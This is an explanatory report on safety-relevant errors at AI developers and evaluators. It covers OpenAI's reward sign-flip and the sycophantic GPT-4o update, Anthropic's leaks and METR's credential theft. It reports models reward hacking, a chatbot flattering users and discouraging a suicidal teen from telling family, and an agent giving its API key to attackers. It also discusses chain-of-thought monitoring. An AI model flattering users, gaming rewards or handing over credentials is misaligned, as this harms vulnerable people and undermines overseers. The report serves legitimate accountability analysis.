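# Serious operational errors at safety-focused AI organisations: stated commitments and practice

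## Stated safety commitments and the ways practice departs from them

Organisations that build or test advanced AI sometimes fail to carry out their own safety intentions, for example because someone enters a wrong setting in a training run or a warning never reaches the person who could act on it. The best-documented of these errors date from 2025 and 2026. They occurred at two companies, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), and at two bodies that test such companies' models, the nonprofit METR and the British government's AI Security Institute. All four say publicly that reducing AI risks is central to their work, so their errors are evidence of how far people can rely on their promises.

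In an early case from 2019, researchers at OpenAI were training GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, to continue book passages in a cheerful tone. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the method. Hired labellers read the opening of a passage with four possible continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. The team used about 5,000 of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score continuations by how well they matched the labellers' preferences. GPT-2 then wrote about two million continuations, the reward model scored them, and the training software adjusted GPT-2 to produce more continuations like those that scored well.

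Chasing that score alone ruins the prose. In one trial without any restraint the model produced strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The team therefore subtracted a penalty that grew as the model's writing drifted away from that of the original GPT-2:

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a continuation, π is the probability that the model in training gives it, ρ is the probability that the original model gives it, and β is the weight of the penalty. Researchers call this a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

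Then someone reorganised the code, and the change flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues note that this would usually produce incoherent text. Maximising −R would have turned the penalty for departing from ordinary English into a bonus. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. They do not give the algebra, but the most likely reading is that the two flips cancelled for that term, so the software in effect maximised −r − β log(π/ρ). The model kept writing natural English while being trained to get the lowest score it could.

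The team had told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative and never to choose it, however cheerful, so such text scored lowest. With the sign of the reward reversed, it scored highest, and the model soon wrote nothing else, no matter how innocent the opening. Ziegler and colleagues described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only once the run had finished. They suggested an equivalent of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets assembly-line workers halt production, so that any labeller who saw something wrong could stop the training.

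The researchers reported no harm from the episode, and OpenAI published the same account, almost word for word, in *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the paper, now runs Anthropic, and his co-author Geoffrey Irving became chief scientist of the AI Security Institute.

### Safety-focused by their own account

This report calls organisations "safety-focused" if they describe themselves that way, without judging whether the description is true. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls safety "core to our mission". Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* describes the company as "a safety-first company". METR says its purpose is to publish evidence about AI systems and their risks "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". The AI Security Institute exists to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks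 posed by advanced AI". OpenAI and Anthropic sell the technology whose risks they warn about. METR and the Institute do not sell it, and mainly ask the public to trust their skill and independence as testers.

A stated safety commitment is a public statement of what an organisation will or will not do for safety. It is most useful for comparing word and deed when an outsider can check it. OpenAI's charter says it is "committed to doing the research required to make AGI safe", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. That commitment is too general for OpenAI to break on a particular day. METR makes a more specific commitment, saying that it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. It also says that it has taken no funding from AI companies, though it does use free access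 to their models. Someone with access to METR's accounts could check the funding claim.

Developers' most serious safety promises are conditional. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls them if-then commitments, meaning that the developer will take given precautions if a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability. METR prototyped an early version of this approach, and many developers have since adopted policies based on it. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a published framework for managing catastrophic risk from its models.

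### Four kinds of gap

An organisation's practice can depart from its promises in at least four ways.

- Operational error: the organisation fails to carry out what it intended. The flipped sign of 2019 is an example, since nobody at OpenAI wanted that model.
- Missed procedural step: the organisation omits, or completes late, a check or document that its own rules require. A company that promises a safety report with every release, and then puts a model on sale a month before the report appears, has missed a step.
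- Amended commitment: the organisation changes the promise, openly or quietly. A mild example, since a mission is looser than a promise, is the British institute's. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which used the body's earlier name, the mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity"; the present wording speaks of informing governments.
- Deliberate breach: the organisation knows what it promised, could do it, and acts against it while leaving the promise in place. A developer that has ruled out selling a model for some purpose, and then sells it for that purpose in secret, would be committing one.

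An operational error is evidence of how well an organisation's staff, software and checks produce the outcome it wanted, while a deliberate breach is evidence that it could have kept its commitment but ranked something else higher. Bengio and colleagues draw a similar line for AI systems between malfunction, where the system fails to operate as its developer or user intended, and malicious use, where someone sets out to cause harm. Errors and breaches need different remedies. A cord for labellers to pull might well have saved the 2019 run, but it would be of little use if managers had already decided to ignore it.

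Missed steps and amended commitments are harder to interpret. A late report may mean that someone forgot it or that someone put the launch date first. It can even be unclear whether the organisation was required to take the step. When CyberScoop, a computer security news site, asked OpenAI to clarify its policies in connection with one model release, a spokesperson pointed to passages in the Preparedness Framework. One of them limits the framework's focus to deployments with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing report does not already address. Under that wording, a company can skip a new assessment without breaking any rule if it has judged the model's abilities correctly, though an outsider who had read only the general promise might reasonably have expected one.

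OpenAI says it designed the Preparedness Framework to be revised as particular safety methods become obsolete. That seems a fair reason, because AI changes quickly and a rule written for one generation of models may suit the next one badly. But the same flexibility would also let a company drop a promise as soon as it became hard to keep. An amendment is much weaker evidence of bad intent if the company announces and explains it well before the promise requires anything than if it appears unannounced in the week of a launch.

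The line between competence and intent is also not entirely clear. An organisation chooses how much checking to pay for, and repeating an error after a warning reveals something about its priorities as well as its skill. Outsiders often learn of an error from the organisation that made it, which has an obvious reason to present a choice as a slip. It is therefore best to treat "error" as the organisation's own account until logs or an outside reviewer with access to internal evidence confirm it.

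### How developers train and test models

The cases of 2025 and 2026 involve a few technical ideas, and the main one already appears in the 2019 run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score called the reward signal, and is adjusted slightly to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from a reward model that imitates human preferences, as in 2019, or from a mechanical check, such as whether a mathematical proof is correct. The training software uses only this number and has no separate record of what the designers wanted, so training can run just as smoothly when the score has the wrong sign.

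The number can also mislead when the code is sound. In the same project, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise, using 60,000 human comparisons. They told labellers to mark down inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The resulting model copied whole sentences from its source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. For the Reddit posts, labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones by 96% to 4%. The team suspected that some labellers had just checked for copied text so that they could work quickly. This is a borderline case of operational error. The software worked as designed, but the team wrote that they had "failed to detect and penalize" the copying, which they attributed partly to weak quality control.

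Reinforcement learning also produced the models that reason in writing. OpenAI says its reasoning models can write "a long internal chain of thought before responding to the user". A chain of thought is the working that a model writes before it answers or acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains that the reward usually depends on the final answer and not on the working. Training therefore puts little direct pressure on the working to look acceptable. Safety researchers value it because it may reveal things that the reward would punish in an answer, including an intention to cheat. For example, models exploiting flaws in their training tasks have written "Let's hack". Monitorability is the extent to which an observer can detect a model's intentions by reading such text.

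That advantage depends on how training works. If the reward signal starts to cover the chain of thought, the model can learn to write reasoning that scores well, and that reasoning may become a poorer guide to how the model reaches its decisions. Training a model's answers to look good can also affect its reasoning, because the same parts of the network often generate both. "Chain of Thought Monitorability" (2025), written partly by staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and the AI Security Institute in a personal capacity, recommends that developers measure monitorability and weigh it when deciding what to train and release. It does not call for an absolute rule against grading the reasoning, since some forms of grading might make models safer. It also warns that a chain of thought is an incomplete record and can look harmless when the model is not.

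Developers and outside testers use structured tests, called evaluations, to assess the abilities or tendencies of finished and unfinished models. Some evaluations are lists of questions. Others give the model a computer and a goal, such as breaking into a practice system. The computers and network the model works on are called the test environment. Testers usually intend to isolate this environment by limiting the model's internet access or the files it can reach, which is known as sandboxing. Sandboxing can fail if people configure these limits incorrectly.

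Many evaluations also run without some of the protections a model has in public use. One reason is that a filter can hide how the model itself behaves. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) that it tested the model's responses to requests for forbidden content "without system-level safeguards", to check that the model's underlying behaviour is acceptable by itself. The research group FAR.AI adds in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that attackers may get round the safeguards by tricking the model, retraining it or stealing it, and that a developer that has tested only the protected version will not know what the model can do without them. FAR.AI wants companies to report tests of both versions.

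Even with the filters switched off, a model may refuse to answer. Researchers in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes explain in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* that ordinary models often refuse questions about cyberattacks or biological weapons, so a test of dangerous knowledge may record only the refusal. Developers therefore also train "helpful-only" versions, which comply with every request, even harmful ones.

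OpenAI describes its general approach as layering defences so that "all of them would need to fail for a safety incident to occur". In a test of dangerous capabilities, the tester may have deliberately removed several of those layers. A helpful-only model with its filters off may attack whatever target its instructions appear to name. Whether that target is a practice machine or somebody's real one then depends largely on the network settings.

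## OpenAI's release of an over-agreeable ChatGPT model in April 2025

The flipped reward of 2019 affected one experimental model, but OpenAI's training mistake in April 2025 affected a product that hundreds of millions of people used. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly pursue[s] human approval".

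OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave, and the version of 11 April, two weeks before the release, has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". The section says the assistant is there to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". The content of a factual answer should not change with the user's phrasing or opinion. When users ask for a critique, the assistant should offer constructive feedback and not be "a sponge that doles out praise". It should not tell even white lies. In one worked example, a user shares a haiku about eating McDonald's in a hotel room, and OpenAI marks a warm reply as a violation because it never mentions that the poem lacks the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern.

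The rule is specific enough for an outsider to check against ChatGPT's replies, but it covers only how the model should behave and does not commit OpenAI to testing for flattery before each release.

### What changed in training

OpenAI explained the release in two postmortems, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* from the end of April and the much fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) from 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

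When OpenAI updates a ChatGPT model, its engineers test many small training changes separately, combine the promising ones and evaluate the result. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

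An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give them 4 and 9. Training on the primary signal alone favours the candid answer. If user ratings count equally, the flattering answer wins by 15 to 12, even though the primary signal has not changed. If they count a quarter as much, the candid answer still wins by 9 to 8.25, but another small change in favour of flattery could reverse the result. That would fit OpenAI's observation that each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company did not give the real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that later examined the update concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

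This case resembles OpenAI's copying summariser more than the flipped-sign bug. Nobody has reported a bug in the code. The score rewarded behaviour its designers did not want, and they failed to notice before release.

### How the update passed OpenAI's checks

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which put fixed sets of prompts to a model, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results "generally looked good". OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of people using the old version with those of a small number of users given the new one, who seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of this candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. How often users returned had by then become an important measure for the ChatGPT team.

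The A/B test was a weak check on flattery because it measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on such ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would be expected to do well.

OpenAI also ran safety evaluations that could block a launch, but it says these dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. It did test answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. Its release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Research on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, was not yet part of the process either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that work on sycophancy tests was already under way, and that Anthropic had built one in 2022. Technical difficulty therefore seems unlikely to be the main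 reason for the gap. OpenAI knew about the problem and had forbidden sycophancy in writing, but it prioritised other checks.

Before launch, expert testers spend time talking to each new model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some of them did say that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about the change in tone and style. But a member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the New York Times that the team had found that HH felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees told the newspaper that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

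These accounts agree that testers had doubts and that OpenAI launched the model anyway, but they differ on how clear the warning was. Managers misread a weak signal if testers had only a vague unease, but if testers had named the behaviour that the Model Spec forbids, managers decided that users' approval mattered more. Several of the employees spoke anonymously and OpenAI has an obvious interest in the milder version, so the question remains open without the messages themselves.

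OpenAI asked whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and chose to launch because trial users had responded well. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," it wrote. The flattery was an operational error, but OpenAI also chose to release the update after a warning. An Andon cord of the kind that Ziegler and colleagues proposed would have needed a rule that the testers' doubts could stop the launch, which OpenAI did not have.

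### Release, rollback and reported harm

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had expected a fairly subtle change and did not announce it in advance, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users complained almost at once. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

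Some of the replies were merely silly, as when ChatGPT told a user who jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea "has potential". Others were worrying. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, relays a Bloomberg report that a user posing as someone with an eating disorder asked for affirmations and received slogans in praise of hunger. OpenAI said the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and that this raised mental health concerns.

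The rollback did not end the problem. OpenAI said it had returned users to a version with "more balanced" responses, but that version, from late March, had also drawn complaints. eWeek's *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* described users who found the model relentlessly chipper and unwilling to challenge even their worst ideas after an update on 27 March. Altman also wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because doing so would have undone gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

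The same investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalised and three died. These cases suggest that the problem went beyond the April update, which was live for less than a week and should not be blamed for all of them. OpenAI was poorly placed to measure the problem because it was not then searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

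### The promised changes

The May postmortem lists six changes to the way OpenAI releases models:

- treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision
- improve the offline evaluations and A/B tests
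- test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
- announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations

OpenAI also said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. In the April postmortem, it had promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction and to let people choose between several default personalities.

The best evidence that OpenAI followed through comes from its sycophancy testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in August, gives sycophancy scores on a fixed set of conversations, where lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its replacement, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI also scored answers for sycophancy during training and used the scores as a reward signal. This addresses the problem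 directly, though a model trained against one measure of flattery may still flatter in ways that measure does not detect. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health issues, but still unable to pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation.

OpenAI later widened its tests. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced an evaluation of emotional reliance and reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. By November 2025, OpenAI's standard review before release included evaluations of emotional reliance and of conversations showing signs of delusion, psychosis or mania.

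It is less certain whether bad results on such tests would stop a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that both new models did slightly worse on the emotional reliance evaluation than the models they replaced. OpenAI released them and said it was investigating. It had some grounds for releasing them, because in early trials with users the Thinking model did better than its predecessor, and the apparent decline in the Instant model was statistically weak. OpenAI made a similar judgement in May 2026 with GPT-5.5 Instant, when it found that declines on emotional reliance were not statistically significant and saw no rise in bad responses during live trials. Both decisions are defensible, and OpenAI disclosed the awkward results, as it had promised. But it had also committed to "blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative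 signals", and it has not said how bad a result must be to block one. Outsiders cannot tell from a published card whether testers objected or whether anyone held a model back.

There is less evidence on the other promises. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). This is close to the alpha phase, although the partners were selected rather than ordinary users who opted in. Customers can now choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "quirky". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that can block even internal use of a model, but OpenAI introduced them after a 2026 security incident and because of the model's hacking ability.

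The promise about long-term satisfaction is the hardest to assess. OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company looks at whether people return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Return visits may reflect usefulness, but people had also come back to HH, the over-agreeable model.

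### The lawsuits

The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. In March, before the April update, he had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. After the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations and said it was working to make ChatGPT more supportive in a crisis. In July 2026, Digitalic's *Sycophancy* reported that the case was heading for a jury.

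Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was excessively sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese register of corporate incidents that cites the Associated Press. The plaintiffs' claim concerns GPT-4o as a whole, launched in May 2024, so OpenAI's admissions about one later update in its postmortems do not settle it.

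*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints that eight state attorneys general filed against the company on 14 October 2026. The attorneys general mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. They also cite the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. OpenAI's postmortems describe the flattery as an accident. The record of the April release gives the states some support, since HH did well on return visits and OpenAI launched it despite its testers' doubts. But the record does not show that anyone wanted a flattering model, and OpenAI would probably not have withdrawn the update within days if flattery had been the aim.

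The families' cases are still going through the courts. On 1 December 2026 KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported from San Francisco on relatives waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. One of them, Charbel Habib, lost his 15-year-old son, Mathias.

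## Leaked files and stolen credentials at Anthropic and METR

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released thousands of its website files and then, in a separate incident, the source code of one of its most popular products. That spring, attackers also stole one of METR's credentials, and a bug left some of METR's unpublished data accessible to outsiders. Many companies have ordinary security lapses like these, but they matter more at Anthropic and METR because both organisations also hold things that would be far more dangerous to lose.

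### Anthropic's unpublished website files

Anthropic ran its website from a content management system, an outside supplier's tool for storing and publishing posts, images and documents. Nolan (2026) explained in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that every file staff uploaded was public unless someone marked it private, even if it had never appeared on the site. The system required no login, so anyone who knew how to send it the right request could find and download unpublished drafts. Anthropic appears to have forgotten to change the setting for some of the documents it wanted to keep private.

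Quartz reports that Nolan, a Fortune reporter, found the files herself. Fortune asked two security researchers to assess them. One, Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, counted nearly 3,000 files that Anthropic had not previously published. Fortune told Anthropic on 26 March, and the company then closed public access to the store.

Many of the files were leftovers such as banners and logos. Others included plans for an invite-only retreat in Britain for the heads of large European companies, and an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave. The most newsworthy was a draft announcement of an unreleased model, Claude Mythos. Information Age (2026) reports that the draft called Mythos "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed" and described it as far better at hacking than other models. Because of its hacking ability, Anthropic planned to offer it to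 partner organisations first.

An Anthropic spokesperson blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said the company's AI tools had played no part. The spokesperson described the material as early drafts that did not involve core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. That seems a fair description of most of what Fortune reported, and a draft announcement did not enable anyone to use Mythos. But making files public by default made the mistake easy, because staff had to remember to protect each one. If files were private by default, forgetting to change the setting would only delay publication.

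### The Claude Code leak

Five days later, on 31 March, security researcher Chaofan Shou announced on X that anyone could download the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. The download contained about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of code.

Software companies usually ship a compressed version of their code that computers can run but people can barely read. For debugging, engineers keep a "source map", which links the compressed version back to the original. Anthropic included a source map in a routine Claude Code update that it published on npm, the public registry from which developers install such tools. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, the map pointed to an archive of the original code on Anthropic's cloud storage. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, instead reports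 that Anthropic uploaded the original code directly to npm. If Axios is right, Anthropic made two mistakes, because the archive must also have been open to anyone who had its address.

The code was for Claude Code's "harness", the software around the model that tells it how to use other tools and sets limits on its behaviour. Competitors could study how one of the leading coding products worked and what Anthropic was planning. NDTV's *Anthropic Code Claude Leak Revealed At Least 8 Unreleased Features* lists some of the features one entrepreneur found in the code, including a mode in which Claude keeps running in the background and another in which it splits a task among several workers. Anthropic said the release exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. The release also did not expose the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

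The code still posed some security risk. Roy Paz of the security company LayerX, the other researcher who had assessed the website files, told Nolan that the code could reveal non-public details of Anthropic's internal systems. Sophisticated attackers might use these to look for ways around existing safeguards. Nolan does not report anyone doing so.

After users copied the leaked code to GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, Anthropic asked GitHub to remove the copies. US copyright law lets owners make such requests without first going to court. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that the request temporarily disabled 8,100 repositories, or project folders. Many held legitimate copies of material that Anthropic had itself published about Claude Code. The leak had mainly hurt Anthropic, but the takedown briefly shut down the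 work of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. Within hours, Anthropic narrowed its request to one repository and 96 copies of it, which allowed GitHub to restore the rest.

The request could not have contained the leak anyway. Overnight, a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, used OpenAI's coding tool to rewrite the core of Claude Code in another programming language and published the result as "Claw-Code". Claw-Code was still online a month later. It is unclear whether the rewrite infringes Anthropic's copyright, partly because Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of the original, and American law may not protect work a machine produced by itself.

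### Anthropic's explanation and its earlier promises

Anthropic described the code leak as "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". That is strictly true, since nobody broke in. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, gave a more useful explanation on X. The release process had a few manual steps, and the team had done one of them incorrectly. ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated* reports that he said such a mistake is "never an individual's fault" and blamed the process, culture or infrastructure instead. His team had already made some improvements to the automation and planned a couple more.

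Paz suspected that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, but Anthropic told Fortune that nobody had bypassed them. If Anthropic is right, the safeguards themselves failed to stop the release of half a million lines of private code.

An early version of Claude Code had already exposed its original code in a similar way in February 2025, and Anthropic removed the software and took the code down. Thirteen months later, a person could still publish the code by getting one manual step wrong. It may not have been the same step, but the earlier leak had given Anthropic good reason to automate its checks. Paul Smith, the company's chief commercial officer, attributed the 2026 leak to "process errors" connected with Claude Code's "incredibly rapid release cycle". Anthropic sets the speed of that cycle, so by his account the error resulted partly from the company's priorities.

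Neither leak clearly broke a promise. Anthropic's description of itself as "a safety-first company" is too general to test against a misconfigured website, and its more specific security commitments mostly concern model weights. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company said it had strengthened its security under the Responsible Scaling Policy to make the weights harder to steal. That commitment doesn't cover website drafts or the code of a coding tool. The leaks are best classed as operational errors, since Anthropic exposed material it wanted to keep private.

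Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who works on AI and cybersecurity, wrote to Dario Amodei on 2 April asking him to explain the leaks and recent changes to Anthropic's safety policies, according to Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026). He argued that Claude was a critical part of American national security operations and that the country would lose its advantage if somebody replicated it. The leaked code would help a rival copy the tool around Claude, but not the model. Analysts at the research firm Gartner described both leaks and recent service problems as "reliability and communication failures" and advised buyers to make suppliers demonstrate "operational maturity".

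Anthropic had also asked for some outside criticism. On the day Fortune reported the open website store, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Finding them this way is much better than learning of them from a reporter, and Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing the exercise.

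### METR's stolen key

METR also has a lot to protect. For a report on the risks of frontier AI, it used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and non-public information about how those companies use them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). On 17 February 2026 it published an outline of its security, *How We Protect Confidential Information*. It also held a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an auditor examines the design of security controls at one point in time, but not how well staff follow them afterwards.

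METR (2026) sorts its data into four categories. Of the two less sensitive categories, one covers published material and the other covers unpublished results and access keys for public models. The two more sensitive categories cover private models, models without their usual safeguards, hidden chains of thought, and companies' confidential information, such as training methods and release dates. METR says it designed its rules to keep the more sensitive data behind strict barriers while letting researchers work quickly with the rest.

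In March a researcher with no access to the sensitive categories was running AI agents on a personal rented server. The researcher had deliberately put the server's control panel on the internet, behind a Google login. The panel was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI had written most of it. When the login check broke, the panel "failed open", which means it let everyone in. It gave no warning, and the server stayed open to the public for several days.

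The server held one of METR's API keys, a password that a program sends to an AI company with each request so that the company knows which account to charge. METR suspects that the attackers were searching lists of newly registered websites for amateurish AI projects that might contain such keys. After finding the panel, they asked one of the agents for its key, and the agent gave it to them. They also installed their own credential so that they could return to the server.

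Over the next three weeks they used the key to run public models, consuming about $600,000 worth of credits. METR missed this partly because its own very large evaluations look similar, and its staff were used to strange errors from AI companies' systems, including false messages that they had exceeded a usage limit. Also, not all users of METR's internal dashboard could see when a company was rejecting requests for exceeding such a limit.

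The last reason was that one developer had given METR these credits at no charge. An ordinary customer would have hit a budget limit or received an alarming bill, but METR received no bill and, at the time, could not set a spending limit on this kind of key.

METR eventually realised that the extra usage did not belong to any evaluation, and traced it to the server. It shut the server down, replaced the credentials on it, revoked the researcher's access and told the AI company concerned. Its security consultancy, Calif, checked the findings and made its own assessment. METR then tightened its rules on putting its credentials or data on outside machines and introduced a security review for researchers who want to put an app online. It also added spending alerts where it could.

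### METR's exposed database

In early May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to gain access to frontier models. The attackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses in its public systems. They tried stolen passwords, scanned new services as METR put them online and sent staff deceptive messages. METR turned off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out the scale of the attack.

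One of those services was a website where the public can read transcripts of METR's evaluations. METR had accidentally left open an endpoint through which outside programs could query a database. The endpoint was meant to return only public data, but a bug would have let a skilled user retrieve unpublished evaluation results too. Someone had also mistakenly put some output from sensitive models in the database, which was not supposed to contain anything sensitive.

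METR took the endpoint down in its initial response to the attack but restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. It learned of the bug only when an independent security researcher reported it privately. METR then took the endpoint offline again and paid the researcher a reward.

The attackers had sent some requests to this endpoint before METR first took it down, and did not try it again. METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or obtained private data. It considers it highly unlikely that they read the sensitive transcripts, because they would have had to exploit the bug, work out which records mattered and download them without causing a single error message. This reasoning is persuasive but depends on METR's own records. METR has since extended its logging of database queries, which suggests that the earlier records were less complete than it wanted.

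METR describes both incidents as "near-misses", a term that fits the database better than the key. In the key incident, the attackers took something worth $600,000, although the loss fell on a company that had given it away. It was a near miss in that the same carelessness with a more powerful key could have given strangers weeks of access to an unreleased model, or to one without safeguards. METR's barriers prevented that, because the researcher had no such key. In the database incident, the barrier had already failed, and the data stayed private mainly because the attackers overlooked the bug.

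METR has since hired a head of security and moved its public applications onto systems separate from its internal ones, so one wrong setting should no longer expose private data. It has also published a far more detailed account of its errors than Anthropic gave in its statements to reporters and posts on X. Before publication, METR showed the account to several of the AI companies it works with and made what it calls minor wording changes.

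### Model weights and access to restricted models

None of these errors exposed model weights. A stolen key works only until its owner cancels it, as METR did, but someone who copies the weights can run the model indefinitely on their own computers, without the developer's safeguards. This is why Anthropic's security commitments concentrate on weights and outside groups have tried to score companies on how well they protect them.

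Anthropic's leaks are weak evidence about how well it protects its model weights, since a company may sensibly guard its weights much more closely than its blog drafts. But Anthropic did let material out through a forgotten setting and a mishandled manual step, and one of these mistakes repeated an earlier one. Anyone who assumes that the company is generally very careful should probably lower that estimate a little. METR's case is even weaker evidence about the security of weights, because METR's list of the data it holds includes keys, model outputs and confidential information but not weights.

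Reports of outsiders using one of Anthropic's restricted models are more worrying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a few members of a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. According to Fortune (2026), one of them worked for a contractor to Anthropic. The group guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's habits that hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training company. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used Mythos for hacking.

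Anthropic did not confirm this account. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the company had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. The account is still credible because Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If it is accurate, Anthropic failed to enforce a restriction it had imposed because it considered the model dangerous. That would be a more serious failure than either of the March leaks, even though the group never had the model's weights.

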